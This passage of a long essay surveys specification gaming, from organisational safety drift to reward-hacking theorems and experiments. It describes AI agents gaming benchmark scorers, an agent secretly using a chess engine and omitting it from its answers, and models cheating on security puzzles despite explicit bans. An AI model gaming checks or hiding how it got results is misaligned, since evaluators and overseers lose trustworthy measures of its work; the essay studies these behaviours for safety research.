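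An organisation can move into danger without anyone looking for a loophole. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a workplace as bounded by financial failure, an unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which an accident may happen. People constantly vary how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Management favours variations that cost less, and workers favour those that take less effort. Together, these preferences push the organisation away from the first two boundaries and toward the third.

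Safety precautions can make this drift harder to notice. A plant with several layers of protection can lose one without any visible effect. Whether one person can safely skip a check then depends on whether people in other departments have skipped theirs, and nobody knows about all the skipped checks. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedule and docking procedure all contributed to the accident.

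Leveson builds on this in her account of accidents. She calls such adaptation "an optimization process depending on search strategies", and thinks this makes it predictable and potentially controllable. One of her examples is the Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak in 1984 killed at least 2,000 people. Under pressure to cut costs, the company had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduced the workforce, but no single decision made the plant dangerous. A similar leak the year before had done less harm.

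This looks a lot like search by score. Cost and effort are the score, everyday variations in work are the candidates, and the score leaves out the safety margin. As in the earlier delivery firm example, the omitted variable declines because reducing it saves money.

But the accident itself scores very badly. The CoastRunners boat earned points for circling in the lagoon, while Union Carbide gained nothing from the leak. The company saved money by running the plant in a condition that made a leak more likely, so optimization raised the probability of an accident and chance determined when it happened.

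Bad results may not come soon enough to stop the drift. Suppose a plant has a one in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year, and each year begins with a new cost cut that doubles this chance. By the tenth year the chance is about 10 percent, roughly a thousand times the original. Yet the chance of getting through all ten years without an accident is about 81 percent. Managers at most such plants would have a ten-year record that seemed to show the cuts were harmless.

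Organisational drift also has no single optimizer. Many people each improve their own part of the work, often by different standards, and they can recognise a danger and refuse to go along with it. Accident investigations are a biased sample because they rarely include companies that faced the same pressures and resisted them.

Rasmussen doubts that a wider safety margin is enough, because people adapt to the extra room and use it up. Safety campaigns work against this, but only while they continue. He prefers to identify the boundary of safe operation and make it visible to the people who work near it, so they can learn to deal with it.

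Measuring safety with a poorly chosen metric can backfire. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson warn that punishing workers for mistakes encourages everyone to hide problems. When the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, reports tripled. When it withdrew the immunity, reports fell to about a sixth. Anyone who judged air safety by the number of reports would have mistaken that drop for a large improvement.

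### Where the dividing line runs

Optimization pressure exists in some conventional engineering. It was absent from the lander, the rocket and the reactor, but those examples don't represent everything that engineers build. With or without AI, the important distinction may be whether something is searching for ways to satisfy the specification.

The line also isn't sharp. A programmer who keeps changing code until it passes the tests is searching against those tests, though usually with few candidates and a good idea of what the program is for. An AI system can also fail the way the lander did, by following a badly written instruction it was never trained to exploit.

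An obvious objection is that the searchers conventional engineering has dealt with are all narrow, slow or human. The table lists what each one searches for and what limits it.

| Searcher | What it looks for | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Faster programs that the standard allows | A fixed list of rewrites |
| Program repair tool | Changes that pass a set of tests | Small edits to one program |
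| Synthesis algorithm | A controller that satisfies a formula | The moves in a finite model |
| Speedrunners | A faster way to finish a game | Years of human effort |
| Volkswagen's engineers | A way to pass a laboratory test | The law, and colleagues who might object |
| Company under cost pressure | Cheaper and easier ways to work | Gradual change, and people who notice danger |

The reply is right about the limits, and those limits help explain why some of the remedies worked. Wang and colleagues could build Stack because they knew the kinds of changes compilers make to code. Engineers can check every position in a maze because the robot can't leave it. There is no comparable list of moves to check for an AI agent that can write programs, read files and use a network.

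But the reply doesn't restore the original claim that ordinary software runs into gaps in its specification only by chance. GenProg could do little more than delete, copy and rearrange code, and it still found a gap in the tests for most of the bugs it appeared to fix. The robot in the maze could only move one cell at a time. A searcher doesn't need to be broad or intelligent to exploit a specification, although engineers are more likely to predict what a narrower one will find.

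## Is it provable that no specification withstands a strong optimizer?

Examples of gamed specifications can't show that every specification has a gap, so researchers have looked for a proof. No proof could cover every case, because sometimes a specification states exactly what its designers want, and a stronger optimizer then serves them better. The theorems therefore assume that the specification differs from the aim, along with other conditions, and derive failures ranging from a slight loss to a catastrophe.

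### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hacking in terms of policies. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's probability of taking each action in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) for its expected total under the proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

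J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

So the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other. A tie under either reward doesn't count.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is one point per room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If cleaning a room is all-or-nothing, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the one room it ignores is never worth more than a room it counts.

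The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half of the time and never cleans anything else, earning 0.5 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time, earning 0.4 under the proxy and 1.4 under the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

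Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. It applies when the available policies include an open set, meaning at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. If neither reward is constant across the available policies, the pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all those policies in the same order.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with rewards as the weights and later actions counting for less. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which value grows fastest. Unless two reward functions share that direction, some small step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and an open set of policies has room for that step. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't rule this out, since they contain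 an open set too.

The theorem doesn't show that the disagreement is large or that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless disagreements. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, but a policy that did so would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward. The possibility of such a policy is enough to make the pair of reward functions hackable.

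A second theorem covers finite sets of policies, such as all those that never act at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by adding a condition that the original proof used without stating. The condition is that the policies' visit counts (how often each one takes each action in each state) do not all lie on a single line. When it holds, every true reward has a non-constant proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The condition is needed because the result can fail without it, as it does with only two policies. A non-constant proxy must rank one of the two above the other, so it is either equivalent to the true reward or reverses its ranking.

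The second theorem is of limited help to designers. It guarantees that a safe proxy exists, and the proof constructs one by turning some of the true reward's preferences into ties. But a designer who can't write down the true reward has no obvious way to find or recognise that proxy.

### Errors in the facts about the world

An optimizer can also exploit a mistake in D, the assumed facts about the world, as the agent trained inside a learned model of Doom did. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models of the world exploitable if, under the same reward function, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

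Its main theorem matches Skalse and colleagues' first one. If the policies include an open set, any pair of models whose values aren't constant either is exploitable or ranks every policy identically. The earlier proof doesn't work here, because value isn't a weighted sum of a model's probabilities. The new proof compares the direction in which each model's value rises fastest as the policy changes, and shows that these directions can agree everywhere only if the models rank the policies identically.

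A finite set of policies does not guarantee that a safe pair of differing models exists. In the counterexample, every possible model ranks the three policies in the same order, so no two models differ in their rankings. This particular failure is harmless, but the paper leaves open when a guarantee is possible.

The paper also measures how much an error matters. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any action, measured as the most by which they can disagree about an event's probability. Both models can prefer opposite policies by more than ε only if the agent's planning horizon exceeds

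H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With δ at 1 percent and ε equal to one step's full reward, H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends H to 101 steps. An agent that plans over a short horizon can therefore use an imperfect model with limited risk, but long-term planning requires a very accurate one.

### Valued things left out of the objective

Hackability doesn't measure how bad the outcome could be. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize Russell's argument about omitted variables and give conditions under which the outcome could be arbitrarily bad.

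In their model, the world has L attributes and a person values more of each. The proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. All of them compete for limited resources, so once the limit is reached, more of one means less of another. Two further conditions then make complete optimization harmful:

1. Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of true value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set.
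2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

For any level u, however bad, optimizing the proxy then eventually brings true value down to u or lower if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

For example, let the true value be x + y, the proxy be x alone, and the resource limit be eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. If x and y both start at zero, raising x to 0.5 pushes y down to about −1.05, and raising x to 0.69 pushes it down to about −5.07. x can approach ln 2 (about 0.693) but never reach it, and y falls without limit as x gets closer. If y couldn't fall below −1, the true value would drop by at most about 0.51.

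The theorem doesn't show that every omission is disastrous. It has the same limits as Russell's argument, and the damage also stays small if even the lowest value of the omitted attribute is tolerable. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), records reviewers' concerns about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and how transparent the conditions are.

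Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how correction can help. In their example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16, and that the recommender raises revenue and engagement together. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. If optimization continues, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 and the others fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. (The loss stops there, because with this limit the recommender gains nothing by pushing the other two below zero.)

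A person who could change the proxy would stop at 20. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule, the person rewards the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, and chooses again as the world changes. At the start, another unit of resource adds seven times as much value in revenue or engagement as in diversity or well-being. When all four attributes are at 5, another unit adds the same value in any of them, and the person should switch the optimizer off.

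Improvement is guaranteed only under demanding assumptions. The person must know which attributes matter most at the moment, and the agent must not waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with the corrections. Without the assumption about waste, the plan with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the agent off immediately. Alternatively, any gain on a suitable proxy would be a real gain if the agent could hold every omitted attribute constant, but it would then have to protect things that nobody had listed.

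An objective can also fail without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a proxy that gives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate state as well as a large reward for the final goal. Suppose the goal is worth M but each visit takes 100 steps, while waiting at the intermediate state earns M/20 per step. Going to the goal earns an average of M/100 per step, so the agent waits and never reaches the goal. Shaping rewards for intermediate steps could cause the same problem.

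### How much a safe objective has to say

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, and agents that know their environment well enough to maximize the proxy exactly.

Let v be the lowest acceptable average true reward. Let b be a baseline, equal to the average true reward from perfectly optimizing a proxy unrelated to what people want, plus half a standard deviation. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any single chosen outcome. The number of bits of information that a safe proxy carries about the true reward is then at least

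D(v‖b) / p,

where D(v‖b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability b. The division by p reflects the need for contingency plans. If the agent can't reach the first safe outcome that the proxy identifies, the proxy has to identify another.

With v at 0.5 and b at 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That would be a lot of human feedback but not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures by considering a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

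The bound is so high mainly because the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe doesn't help predict whether any other is. But people can judge many outcomes at once, for example by rejecting all those in which the power grid fails, without listing them.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p might stay tiny, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same circumstances. This seems doubtful for broad groups. An agent can nearly always leave a power grid running, even though it can't choose the exact log of everything that happens on the grid next year. If p is close to one, the bound in the example drops to about 4 bits. The theorem is a warning about objectives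 that fail to generalise, but it doesn't establish how well real objectives generalise.

### Neglecting whatever nobody evaluates

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim to derive reward hacking from five axioms that they consider undeniable:

1. The quality of a task's output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
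3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent's resources are finite.
5. When an agent can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

The main result needs only the first four, along with an assumption about how the agent divides its effort. Let wᵢ be the importance of quality i to the designer and rᵢ its weight in the evaluation. The agent behaves as if an evaluated quality had the weight

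λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ,

and an unevaluated one had only (1 − λ)wᵢ. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to aims it shares with the designer. More effort always improves a quality, but by less each time. Wang and Huang show that the agent then never puts more effort into an unevaluated quality than the designer would want, and usually puts in less.

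Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort for two equally important qualities, and each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer wants the agent to spend 50 units on each. If only the first is evaluated, with rᵢ = wᵢ and λ = 1/2, the agent spends 80 on the first and 20 on the second. The total value falls from 14.1 to 13.4, about 5 percent.

Under-investing in unevaluated qualities is neglect, and it doesn't have to defeat the purpose of the specification. A student who spends more time on examined topics than on unexamined ones still learns the examined topics. The agent in this model can score higher on an evaluated quality only by improving it. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that placed itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. Wang and Huang's main result includes nothing like this. They do discuss agents that degrade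 their own evaluation, but only as conjecture. Neglect becomes gaming when the neglected quality is the point of the task, as finishing the race was in CoastRunners.

A critic would probably reject the second axiom, or at least how Wang and Huang use it. They count a reward model that gives a single overall score as covering one dimension, but a single score can depend on every quality. If the score in the example were the sum of both qualities, the agent would divide its effort 50–50, as the designer wants. The proof requires some quality to have no weight at all in the evaluation, which is a stronger assumption than that the evaluation produces fewer numbers than there are qualities. Real evaluations often do leave something out, but this has to be checked case by case.

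The fifth axiom supports a second result, about agents with many tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality dimension, 10 tools produce 55 dimensions and 100 tools produce 5,050. A team that evaluates five dimensions per tool covers 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking grows more severe as coverage falls.

The fall in coverage follows from their assumptions, but the growing severity doesn't. In the two-quality example, the designer loses 5 percent when the evaluation covers only one quality. With the same weights and 100 equally important qualities, the designer loses only about 0.5 percent when the evaluation covers one, because the agent has little to gain from a single quality and mostly follows the aims it shares with the designer. The loss would grow if the evaluation put ever more weight on the few qualities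 it covered.

### Deviations under a good specification

Even a perfect objective doesn't guarantee a system that satisfies it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, divide the shortfall of a trained system into three parts:

- approximation error, because the best possible behaviour may be beyond what the model can represent;
- estimation error, because developers train on a limited sample of the situations the system will meet;
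- optimization error, because training stops before it finds the best version of the model.

A network trained to recognise insects may learn to look for leaves, because most photographs of insects include them. It then fails to recognise an insect on a bare table, although its objective was to label every picture correctly.

Maier and colleagues conclude that a trained system almost surely deviates from its objective. This is convincing, but it gives little indication of how large the deviation is, and it may be negligible. Such errors also aren't specification gaming, since the network that misses the insect scores worse for it. They are closer to coding errors in ordinary software, where the specification is right but the machine doesn't meet it.

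Optimization error may even be protective, because a search that stops early may never reach a high-scoring gap in the objective. Maier and colleagues recommend stopping early as one way to limit optimization, which accepts more optimization error to avoid a worse error. They argue for such limits because nobody can find out in advance the point at which more optimization will begin to do harm. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish that every system has such a point.

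### Results on the other side

Some theorems show that optimizing a flawed proxy can help. Marklund and colleagues prove one that they call Goldilocks' Law. Start from the best default behaviour available without any knowledge of the environment or of people's aims, and choose new behaviour P to maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence of P from the default).

Here λ measures optimization pressure. Some proxy, used with some λ above zero, gives a better result than the default, however little information about people's aims the designer can convey. This requires only that some of the equally good default policies sometimes turn out better than others. For example, if a robot could equally well turn left or right, even an unreliable hint about which is better justifies a slight preference for the suggested direction.

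The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists but gives no method for finding it, and the improvement may be too small to be useful. A quantilizer's guarantee is more practical, but it depends on a safe base distribution.

Whether a specification withstands a strong optimizer also depends heavily on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Kwa and colleagues studied this in 2024 for systems that are penalized for diverging from a base model. When errors are heavy-tailed, their probability falls slowly as their size grows. For example, suppose an error larger than t has a base probability of 1/t², so an error of at least a million has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 1,000 adds at least 1,000 points to the average proxy score, at a divergence of only about 0.02 nats. The system's true performance hardly changes, because it behaves as before in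 the other 999 of every 1,000 cases.

With light tails, the same trick requires a very large divergence. If an error larger than t has a base probability of e⁻ᵗ, making an error larger than a million occur once in 1,000 uses takes a divergence of about 1,000 nats. A modest penalty on divergence rules this out, and the optimizer does better by improving what people actually value.

That reassuring result requires the errors to be both light-tailed and unrelated to true value. A score capped at 100 can't have heavy tails, but an optimizer can still exploit a gap in the scoring that gives 100 to worthless behaviour. The size of the errors relative to real differences in quality also matters. Maier and colleagues summarise results showing that optimization stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's errors, but they point out that developers can't check this condition directly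 if they can't write down the goal.

### When the specification is the goal

In some domains, people can write down the goal itself. If a chess program's developers only want it to win, they can reward it with a point for a win and nothing for a loss. The proxy and the true reward are then equivalent, which is the exception that Skalse and colleagues' first theorem allows. A stronger search finds better moves, and the developers welcome even the strange ones that no person would have played.

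However, a program has to enforce the rules of chess by tracking the position, rejecting illegal moves and recording the result. The chess agents in Palisade's experiments had access to that program, and some of them tampered with the game when they couldn't win it on the board. An engine that can only submit moves to a program that checks them can't do this. The gap was in the software that was supposed to apply the definition of winning, not in the definition itself.

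A machine-checked proof is similar. Mathematicians state a theorem in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step of a proposed proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the checker works and nobody adds a false axiom, a search over billions of candidate proofs is no more dangerous than a search over ten, because any proof that passes proves the statement. Wang and Huang accept that in formal verification an evaluation could cover every dimension of quality, but they consider this unrealistic for general AI.

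The remaining source of error is the statement itself. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone forgets to write "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A system rewarded for proving or disproving the statement could then earn the full reward with a one-line disproof, which the checker would correctly accept.

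Whether a specification is exact also depends on what people want from the task. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward for a narrow task can serve as a proxy for people's broader values, and that the pair will then be hackable. A chess program that takes over a hospital's computers to search more positions plays better chess but endangers patients. Likewise, a proof can be correct but useless to a mathematician who wanted to understand why the theorem is true.

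These gaps are easier to inspect than those in a reward for helpful conversation. A mathematician can check whether a one-line theorem states what was intended without reading its thousand-page proof, and engineers can test whether a chess server accepts illegal moves without knowing what a good move is.

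## What happens when a gamed specification is tightened?

A designer who finds a gap in a specification can patch it. In a 2019 public debate about the dangers of advanced AI, the researcher Yann LeCun wrote that one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding terms to an objective when it led to unforeseen bad behaviour. Ben Pace, a writer on AI safety, preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

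In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), Pace replied that if the only danger is that someone accidentally gives a system a bad input, its developers can wait for problems and fix them. But if a government's computers are insecure, an attacker may already be inside by the time anyone notices. Pace argues that people who patch one flaw and then relax are assuming that no stronger optimizer is looking for similar flaws. He compares them to prison guards who start watching one office where prisoners might dig a tunnel, so the prisoners dig in the office next door.

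When a specification is tightened, an AI system may switch to a similar behaviour that the new rule misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called this the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's article of that name describes a system whose best option is some behaviour X. Its designers add a penalty that they believe covers X, but the next-best option may then be X′, the behaviour most like X that doesn't trigger the penalty. A neighbouring behaviour often scores nearly as well because it gets its points in the same way. Suppose that X scores 100, a slight variation on it scores 99, and honest behaviour scores 60. Subtracting 50 points from X alone lowers the optimizer's best available score by only one point.

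The prediction holds only if such a neighbour exists, the patch misses it, and the optimizer can reach it. Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI system could learn from enough example patches to work out the rest, without learning to manipulate the people who write them. One comment on the post objects that people who write patches usually know the system well enough to make them fairly general. Another gives a real example: Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame and several times found a nearby strategy after the rules changed.

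A comment on Pace's post lists "Maybe hacks are enough" among the ways that things could still go well. The commenter disliked this argument because it's unclear how general a fix can be and still count as a hack. In experiments, it matters a great deal how general the fixes are.

### An attacker and a patcher

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, tested patching directly on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, each consisting of a set of tasks and software that scores an agent's work. Their system, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to attack the scoring. It maps how the benchmark works, checks it for eight common types of flaw, and writes a program that tries to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks. The program must run the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to an agent taking the test.

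BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it got credit for fewer than 90 percent of the tasks. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so a designer could fix dozens of the single-task flaws and hardly change the overall result.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent read each successful attack and patch the benchmark against it. The original attacks almost entirely stopped working. But when BenchJack searched the patched benchmarks for new attacks, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability, was among those that remained highly vulnerable.

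The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. Wang and colleagues continued attacking and patching these, for three rounds in all. The share of exploitable tasks fell each round, from near 100 percent to under 10 percent, and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

They left out the other six because of how those benchmarks work. In some of them, for example, the agent and the scoring software run in the same process. A patch there can add another check, but the agent may be able to interfere with the new check as well. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "design choices to be undone". The remedy is to move the scoring somewhere the agent can't reach, which closes a whole class of gaps without anyone having to list them. (The division isn't perfectly neat, since poor separation was also part of the main flaw in SWE-bench Pro, which did respond to patching.)

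The result of under 10 percent therefore comes from benchmarks that had already responded well to one patch. It isn't an estimate of what three rounds would do for a typical benchmark.

A result of zero also means only that BenchJack found no new attack. Suppose each audit had a 10 percent chance of finding a remaining exploit. A single audit would miss it 90 percent of the time, while 50 independent audits would have a 99.5 percent chance of finding it at least once. The attacker and the patcher were both built on the coding agent Claude Code, so both may miss exploits that a different attacker would find. A falling exploitation rate doesn't show that a patched benchmark still accepts correct work.

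### Rules that grow after every exploit

BenchJack's cycle ended on two benchmarks, but a similar cycle with written regulations had not ended after 100 rounds. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took a real regulation and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes.

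A language model read the rules and how outcomes would be scored, then wrote plans for doing well. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. Another language model worked out what each plan would do in the simulation and scored it, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring kinds of plan more likely. After each round, the system wrote a patch for every successful exploit, and any later plan that violated a patch earned no points.

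The trained model's strategies matched about 61 percent of the amendments that Liu and colleagues had removed. The same number of strategies from the untrained model matched about 54 percent. Many of these loopholes are public knowledge, so the model may have known about them before training. Training had no clear advantage in the 40 rule systems with invented loopholes. The untrained model did better than the trained one in the half set in fictional worlds (about 61 percent to 52) and worse in the other half (about 44 percent to 52).

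For five of the historical systems, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100, and new loopholes accumulated until the end. In the simulations of drug patents and credit cards, the model kept the underlying exploit and adapted its plans to the wording of the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches addressed how an exploit had earned its points but didn't change the mechanism. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

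However, the highest scores mostly came early, and many of the later plans scored poorly. So a growing list of loopholes doesn't mean the harm stayed constant. The patches may have pushed the model toward less and less worthwhile exploits, even though it never ran out of them.

Heavier penalties, probably the simplest version of LeCun's remedy, were less effective. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first successful loophole but still went on to find most of the historical ones. A larger penalty still applies only to outcomes that the rules already count as bad.

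In the drug-patent simulation, the patches came in roughly the same order as real reforms. The earliest matched a change Congress made in 2003, the next ones matched a limit the Supreme Court set in 2013, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed. The model could have learned this history from its training data, so the match is poor evidence that it can anticipate reforms. But it is a reminder that legislators have long been patching rules against people determined to find loopholes, and still are.

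The experiment has other weaknesses. A language model decided whether a strategy matched an amendment, although its decisions agreed with human judgments in 93 of 100 cases. Software also wrote the patches, and an experienced regulator might have written broader ones. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage.

### Repairing the reward

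A patch doesn't have to be a rule that somebody writes after an incident. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a flawed reward and learn a correction to it from people's preferences. If r is the original reward for a step, the new reward is

r + g,

where g is the correction.

Their method first trains an agent on the current reward. It then shows a person pairs of examples, one from this agent and one from a reference policy, which is some existing way of doing the task that need not be very good. The person picks the better one. The method adjusts g to fit these choices, mostly by lowering the reward for bad behaviour that had scored too high, and leaves the reward unchanged where it already matched them. Then it trains the agent again and repeats the comparison, so each round covers the behaviour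 the optimizer has moved to since the last correction.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on three of Pan and colleagues' settings (traffic, the COVID epidemic and insulin dosing) and on a small game about watering tomatoes. In all four, the repaired reward produced better behaviour than the reference policy did. Repairing the reward also matched or beat every other method they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and usually needed fewer comparisons. A reward that is wrong about only a few kinds of step can still have very bad effects, and in such cases a few corrections may be enough.

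They also prove a limited guarantee. If training stops changing the agent's behaviour, the agent must be doing at least as well as the reference policy. If it were doing worse, the person's comparisons would reveal this, and the corrected reward has to agree with the comparisons. The agent's current behaviour would then no longer earn the highest reward, so the next round of training would change it.

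The proof assumes that the person never makes a mistake, that the comparisons cover everything either policy might do, and that training finds the best behaviour for each reward. It also guarantees performance only up to the level of the reference policy, so if that policy is poor, an agent could satisfy the guarantee and still be exploiting a serious gap.

In the experiments, the preferences came from a simulation that knew the true reward. It made some random errors but had no systematic blind spots, whereas a real person could easily miss something that a camera didn't show. In the insulin task, performance eventually got worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimized the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair. Longer optimization did no harm in the traffic and epidemic tasks. So a repair can work under the amount of search used to produce it and still fail under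 more, and BenchJack's clean results have the same limit.

### One word in a chess prompt

Developers of language-model agents can also tighten a task by rewording it. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an earlier chess experiment by Dean Valentine. Hoang told GPT-6 Astra in the prompt that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" against a strong opponent, and that only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the same computer. The prompt didn't forbid using it, but doing so would seem to defeat the purpose of the test. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answers.

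Hoang then changed "your ability" to "your own reasoning". Astra used the engine in only 1 of 10 games, and lost 9 of them.

The samples are small, but the new wording almost certainly made a difference. One game in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence, while twenty games out of twenty suggests a true rate of at least 86 percent.

Hoang also found this wording by searching. He tried 41 versions in three games each and picked the five that looked most promising. If the true rate of engine use had been 50 percent for all 41, about five would still have shown none in three games by chance. The ten new games he ran with each of the five are therefore better evidence. In those games, three versions showed no engine use, one showed it in 1 game out of 10, and one showed it in 3 out of 10.

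Hoang attributes the agent's behavior to ambiguity in the original task. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so it could reasonably treat whatever it can do with the tools on its computer as part of its ability. He argues that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. On this reading, the prompt had an ordinary requirements flaw, which he fixed.

The losses give this reading some support. With the new wording, using the engine was still by far the best way to win, and only a win scored. An optimizer aiming only for the score would have ignored the change. Astra mostly gave up the points instead, and the nine losses show that it didn't find another way to win.

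Brendan Long replied that a system which needs such precise instructions is very dangerous, like a genie that grants wishes literally. Hoang could try every phrasing and see which ones worked, but someone who relies on an AI system for a real task has to know beforehand that it will do what they intended. Few people would guess that an agent may use a chess engine if the prompt includes "ability" but not if it includes "own reasoning".

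Long's objection doesn't contradict Hoang's explanation, since engineers also discover many ambiguous requirements only after something has gone wrong. But Hoang's definition of hacking depends on what the agent understood, whereas Long is concerned with whether the person gets what they wanted. The original prompt fails to get them that, whether or not the agent's behavior counts as hacking.

### When the rule is explicit

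Giving models stricter instructions helps separate misunderstanding from disobedience. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave each of 22 language models 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions. To solve a puzzle, a model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models could search the web, where other people had published solutions.

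The baseline instructions didn't mention cheating. The standard ones told the agents to solve the puzzles legitimately, without searching online for solutions or looking for the answer in the testing system's files. The severe ones listed the banned actions in more detail and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

| Instructions | Tasks with attempted cheating | Tasks solved honestly | Successes that involved cheating |
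|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 26.1% | 78 |
| Standard | 18.6% | 36.0% | 30 |
| Severe | 8.5% | 34.4% | 11 |

Much of the baseline cheating could have been a misunderstanding of the kind Hoang describes, since the agents had a search tool and no rule against using it. Honest solutions became more common under the stricter instructions, which suggests that some agents had been taking shortcuts on puzzles they could have solved. CheatBench's short reminders had a similar effect on most of the models that received them.

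Under the severe instructions, eight models still had at least one success that involved cheating. Misunderstanding can't easily explain this. In seven tasks, the agent referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

The type of cheating also changed. The number of tasks with improper web searches fell from 161 to 25. But the number in which an agent looked for answers in the testing system rose from 15 to 29 under the standard instructions, then fell to 20 under the severe ones. Seven models that had never done this at baseline did it under the severe instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions redirected some of the cheating.

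The instructions banned both kinds of cheating, so the agents weren't exploiting a gap in the rule, even though the result looks like a move to the nearest unblocked strategy. The ban was only a request in the prompt, and nothing in the experiment made cheating impossible. The overall rise from 15 to 20, out of 506 tasks, is also small enough to be due to chance.

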